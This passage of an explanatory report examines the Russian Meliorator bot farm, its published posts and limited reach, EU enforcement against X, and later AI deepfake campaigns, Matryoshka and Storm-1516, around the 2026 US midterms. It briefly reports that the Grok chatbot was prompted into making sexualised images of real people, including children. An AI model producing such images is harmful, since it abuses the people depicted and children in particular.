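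These duties would probably not have exposed the Meliorator server. It held software and mailboxes, so ordinary internet users had nothing to see or report, and the hosting company may not have known what its customer was doing. Uitermark said that the Dutch intelligence services have the power and the task of countering covert influence that uses Dutch infrastructure, even when the target is another country. She explained that state actors like that infrastructure because it is high quality and easy to use.

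X has wider duties because the DSA classes it as a very large online platform. Such platforms must assess at least once a year whether their services create "systemic risks", and must reduce any they find. These risks can include coordinated disinformation campaigns, even though disinformation is often legal. In reducing them, platforms must protect users' privacy and freedom of expression. The European Commission supervises the platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In October 2024, Uitermark thought it was too early to judge whether the platforms were doing enough.

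The Commission had opened a formal case against X in December 2023, partly because it doubted that X's measures against disinformation were effective. It has so far decided only other parts of the case. In December 2025 it issued the first fine under the DSA, charging X €120 million over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. X appealed in February 2026.

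In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting the faults. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that X would improve its advertising archive, give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop prohibiting them from collecting it automatically. This could help outsiders find bot farms without a tip from an intelligence agency. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had found the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit arrangements. The Commission accepted it after clarifying several points and gave X until January 2027 to carry it out.

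The part of the investigation most relevant to Meliorator, which covers X's defences against disinformation, was still open after the fine. Digital Watch's *EU targets X for breaking the Digital Services Act* described it as a broader inquiry into information manipulation and illegal content. AFP reported in July 2026 that the Commission had not completed the case, which it opened in 2023, before the takedown.

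The Commission is also investigating X over Grok, an AI chatbot that users prompted to make sexualised images of real people, including children. The case was undecided in early December 2026, when Vergnolle warned in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that the US administration was pressing European regulators to enforce the law less strictly. She found that X had not mentioned Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, although the chatbot was built into the platform. She argued that if the Commission cannot enforce the DSA over images of child abuse, its ability to act on disinformation is also in doubt. Her concern is reasonable, because most bot farm posts, unlike these images, are not plainly illegal.

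## Did the bot farm reach anyone, and how do later AI operations compare?

The US government published four of the bot farm's posts and almost nothing about who saw them.

### Four posts from late 2023

The U.S. Department of Justice dated the four posts to October and November 2023. Each came from a persona posing as an American and included a video. One persona, claiming to be a constituent of a candidate for federal office, replied to the candidate's posts about the war in Ukraine with a video of Putin justifying Russia's actions. The department did not name the candidate. In another post, "Ricardo Abbott" shared a video about Russia's "gifts" to Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania.

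"Sue Williamson" posted the other two. In one, Putin claimed that the war was not about territory or the balance of power but about the principles of a "New World Order". The other claimed that far fewer foreigners were fighting alongside Ukrainian forces than public estimates suggested. Russian officials tend to stress the number of foreigners on Ukraine's side, so it is not obvious how this claim helped Russia. Perhaps the operators wanted to suggest that few outsiders would risk their lives for Ukraine.

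Three of the four posts were recordings of Putin speaking. The department called the campaign disinformation, and Putin's version of history is open to challenge, but nobody has suggested that the recordings were fake. The deception lay mainly in who appeared to be sharing them. A speech that Americans would recognise as coming from Russia if they saw it on RT looks like a neighbour's opinion when it is shared by an account posing as a man in Minneapolis.

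The four posts are not a representative sample, because prosecutors wanted examples that plainly matched the Russian government's messages. The 968 accounts must have posted much more. As the department described them, none of the four posts told Americans how to vote.

### An account with 23 followers

The only published audience figure comes from the FBI's affidavit. According to Talking Points Memo, Abbott's account, which posted the "gifts" video, had 23 followers. The FBI did not give the reach of the account that replied to the candidate, or of any of the hundreds of others. Neither the FBI nor X has released views, likes or reposts for the network.

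A follower count can overstate or understate an account's reach. Some of Abbott's 23 followers may have been bots, since Meliorator's personas followed one another. But people who don't follow an account can still see its posts through reposts, searches and X's recommendations. The reply to the candidate probably had the best chance of finding real readers, because it appeared beneath the candidate's post, where anyone reading the candidate's account could have seen it.

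Abbott's follower count is still informative because his account was probably a full profile, the most active type. If every account had as many followers as his, the network would have had about 22,000, with some people counted several times. The true total could be much lower, since many accounts were nearly empty, or much higher. The FBI and its partners wrote that the accounts built from real data gathered followers, and a few successful ones could have had more followers than hundreds of accounts like Abbott's combined.

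The FBI can probably determine whether the bot farm reached anyone, because its search warrant covered X's data on all 968 accounts. The FBI has not published what it found.

### Which countries did the operators target?

The agencies appeared to disagree in public about the intended audience. The joint advisory lists seven countries "to and about" which RT affiliates spread disinformation: the United States, Ukraine, Israel and four EU members, including Poland and the Netherlands. The Dutch government, however, described the operation as aimed at the United States, with no indication that it was used in Europe.

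The word "about" explains much of the difference. Abbott's post came from a supposed American and had an English caption, so it may not have reached any Poles, but it could still have put Poland on the agencies' list. All four published posts fit the Dutch description, since each came from a persona that claimed to live in the United States.

The agencies wrote that the bot farm spread disinformation "to" several countries as well as about them, and that its personas represented several nationalities. An invented German would be an odd choice for addressing Americans, though a supposed European who complains about helping Ukraine might impress them. The agencies did not specify which countries were audiences and which were only subjects.

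The two documents may also differ in scope, since the advisory covers everything RT affiliates did with the software from 2022, whereas the ministers were describing only the operation that the agencies disrupted on 24 June 2024. RT could have tried the software on European audiences before the FSB became involved. And "no indication" is weaker than a denial, particularly from ministers whose services had helped write the list of seven countries.

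On the public evidence, the Dutch version is safer to rely on, because no agency has published a post in Dutch, German, Polish or Spanish, or one by a persona that claimed to live in Europe.

### How serious was the threat?

Morris Pasqual, then the acting US attorney for northern Illinois, called the case "a serious and unique threat". Wray called the takedown "a first", meaning that it was the first time the authorities had disrupted a Russian-sponsored bot farm enhanced with generative AI, not necessarily the first one Russia had run.

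The officials based their case on who was behind the bot farm and what its software could do. A security service had gained access to a tool that could produce convincing accounts in bulk, and the tool's developers apparently planned to extend it to Facebook and Instagram. The authorities had good reason to stop the operation early, about four months before a presidential election, but none of this shows that it had worked. None of the officials quoted in the announcement claimed that it had changed anyone's mind.

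A Talking Points Memo reporter was sceptical, describing a scattershot effort to create as many accounts as possible and then feed them the propaganda that Russia shows its own citizens. Long speeches about Eastern European history seemed unlikely to interest most Americans. The reporter also noted how much trouble both the Russians and US law enforcement had taken over a network with so little apparent reach.

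That judgement rests on only one follower count and the two posts cited in the affidavit. Even so, the sceptics have the better case on results, because prosecutors announcing a success had good reason to mention a large audience if they knew of one. They might have left it out to avoid advertising the operators' work, but they published the posts.

### Matryoshka and the invented audience

Researchers and reporters published figures for two Russian operations from the weeks before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, so both can be compared with the bot farm. *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (Bond, 2026) reported that Kremlin-backed groups were reviving tactics from earlier elections, so the operations were not wholly new.

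One later operation is called Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting doll, because its bots hide behind one another. Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, came up with the name and gave its findings to The Insider for *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026). On 11 and 12 September the network published at least eight posts on X, each with two videos. In the videos, which carried a CNN logo, celebrities such as Julia Roberts and Sarah Jessica Parker appeared to call Democrats criminals and urge people not to vote for them.

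In most of the clips, a celebrity had supposedly learned something so disturbing that they could no longer vote Democratic. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quoted Bloomberg's finding that AI had fabricated the celebrity clips. Bloomberg also found "scores" of others with false allegations about Democratic candidates. AI therefore made the message, whereas the published evidence on Meliorator shows only that AI made profile photos.

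The high view counts did not grow the way a human audience's would. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), again drawing on Bloomberg, reported that a clip could reach 200,000 views in its first hour and then gain no more. The posts attracted almost no likes or reposts. When people watch a clip, some of them share it, and interest fades gradually.

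Estimates of the real audience are far smaller, but second-hand. The Stochastic Parrot's *Russia's Bots Manufactured the Number* (2026), an AI-written comparison of coverage by 18 outlets, cites a Mother Jones report that one post with an inflated count had probably reached only a few thousand X users. It also includes an estimate that the reach was "negligible". As of mid-October, it found no settled evidence of an effect on any vote, poll or race.

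Operators might fake views to persuade people who come across a clip that it is worth watching, or to persuade whoever pays for the operation that it is succeeding. The likes from Meliorator's near-empty accounts served a similar purpose on a smaller scale.

Matryoshka also has a wider range than Meliorator had. According to The Insider, it posts the same material on several platforms at once and imitates Western news outlets and human rights groups. In August 2026 it was spreading fake stories about Gabriel Attal, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election.

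### Storm-1516 and the Talarico video

Storm-1516, which researchers have linked to Russian military intelligence, relied less on numbers. On 20 October 2026 a video appeared on X in which a supposed former student made a baseless accusation of sexual assault against James Talarico, a former teacher and the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas.

*Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, gives the fullest description of how the video spread. Someone had set up an X account in September with a real man's name and photo, then waited a month before posting. Fifteen bots shared the video at once, and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers then shared it too. The man whose identity the operators had stolen told the fact-checking site Lead Stories that he was not the person in the video.

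If that account is right, the operators needed the bots only to get the video noticed, and a single share then put it in front of about eight times as many followers as 968 accounts the size of Abbott's would have had combined.

The reported view counts rose from day to day. Shalev reported more than 500,000 views by 21 October. A day later, *Covert Russian election interference group targets James Talarico with disinformation campaign* (Koithan, 2026) cited a New York Times figure of close to a million for deepfakes about the candidate. By 23 October, Meduza was reporting, from NBC News, that one post had passed 1.3 million. The outlets may not have counted the same posts, but growth over several days looks more like real circulation than Matryoshka's sudden stops do. Even so, view counts don't show how many people saw the posts or believed the accusation, and some viewers must have come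 because the fake was in the news.

Another video targeted Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. It imitated a newscast and used pictures of Haya Akbik, a former intern of Brown's, who said the claims attributed to her were "completely made up". Hany Farid, a Dartmouth professor who studies deepfakes, assessed both videos in MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press report. He thought AI had probably generated the Talarico video. He called the Brown video a "fairly low-tech fake", although it too showed signs of AI.

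The attribution to Russia is reasonably strong, but it is based on resemblance and shared accounts rather than domain and email records like those the FBI had for Meliorator. Darren Linvill of Clemson University found that accounts sharing the new videos had also shared earlier Storm-1516 material. The research companies Graphika and Alethea also connected the network to the Talarico videos. Russia's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to the Associated Press and has denied election interference in the past.

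X removed the original posts and suspended the users behind them. A week after the Talarico video appeared, copies were still online, some with hundreds of shares.

| | Meliorator | Matryoshka, autumn 2026 | Storm-1516, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI did | Made profile photos | Fabricated celebrity videos | Generated or altered videos about two candidates |
| Published size | 968 accounts | 16 videos in two days, and scores of others | Videos about two candidates; 15 bots in one first wave |
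| Published reach | 23 followers for one account | Up to 200,000 views in an hour, mostly fake; perhaps a few thousand real users | More than 1.3 million views for one post; real audience unknown |
| Who exposed it | US, Dutch and Canadian agencies | Antibot4Navalny and journalists | Graphika, Alethea and Clemson researchers |
| Who acted against it | The FBI, its US and Dutch partners, and X | No takedown reported before the election | X, which removed the first posts |

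These figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the operations by influence. They do show that an operation's number of accounts is a poor indicator of its reach.

These figures may also leave out some uses of AI. *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026) says that most pro-Kremlin bots are now chatbots supplied with Kremlin narratives, and that Russia creates them by the thousands. This would be a large step beyond Meliorator's automated scenarios. However, the published evidence on Matryoshka and Storm-1516 is mostly about videos and includes no count of accounts run by chatbots.

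Such claims have become harder to check. In October 2026 many people, including Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, suggested that Ukrainian drone strikes on Yandex's data centres had silenced large numbers of Russian bots. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, found that the story was based on a real chart of falling automated internet traffic, but that much of the supposed confirmation was people's impressions that social media felt more pleasant. In a passage quoted by Heer (2026), in *Evidence Does Not Show Decreased Russian Propaganda After Ukrainian Strikes*, she wrote that platforms' restrictions on data had made researchers less able to investigate manipulation. Heer also worried that blaming foreign propaganda for hostility online lets platforms and domestic users off too lightly.

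### Could the United States do it again?

In July 2024, US agencies told the public about Meliorator and published extracts of its code. In autumn 2026, mostly researchers and reporters exposed such operations. The main findings from US intelligence came out through two Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes. Meduza, citing Politico, reported that they described a classified report on Russia's use of AI to undermine trust in candidates and elections. The agencies had found no proven attempt to hack election systems or campaign networks.

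Intelligence agencies were evidently still watching, but the Trump administration has "dismantled or reorganized" offices that tracked foreign influence, according to *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office against foreign information manipulation, the successor to the centre James Rubin had led, arguing that it had helped censor Americans. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she would fold the Foreign Malign Influence Center's core functions into other parts of her organisation.

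The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their elections, has also pulled back. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quoted a New York Times report that the agency had set up a war room in every federal election cycle since 2018 to exchange intelligence with state and local officials. It had also warned the public about foreign disinformation. The newspaper expected the agency to be "largely absent" on election day in 2026. CISA had publicly identified some videos as Russian in earlier elections, but it did not answer the Associated Press's questions about the Talarico and Brown videos.

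CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* reported that thousands of election security workers across the government have been cut since the start of Trump's second term. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, reported that Trump's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million from CISA, which could mean 900 more layoffs.

By contrast, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered cyber and intelligence agencies to make election defence a priority, DiMolfetta reported on 28 September 2026. The order probably covers the Cyber National Mission Force, which took part in disrupting Meliorator. The order came only five weeks before the midterms and does not replace the civilian agencies' contacts with states and companies. States and companies both reported getting less federal help before the midterms, according to DiMolfetta (2026),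 in *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say*.

The United States could probably still repeat the Meliorator takedown. CISA had no documented role in it, and the FBI can seek a warrant under sanctions and money laundering law without a special task force. The FBI would need another tip as specific as the one about RT, and a foreign partner's cooperation if the server were abroad. With fewer specialists looking for such operations, a tip is less likely to arrive or to get prompt attention.

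Seizing domains might not help against the newer operations. Meliorator's operators needed nearly a thousand mailboxes, which made two domains worth seizing. But according to Shalev, the Talarico video started with just one account under a stolen name and 15 bots to share it.
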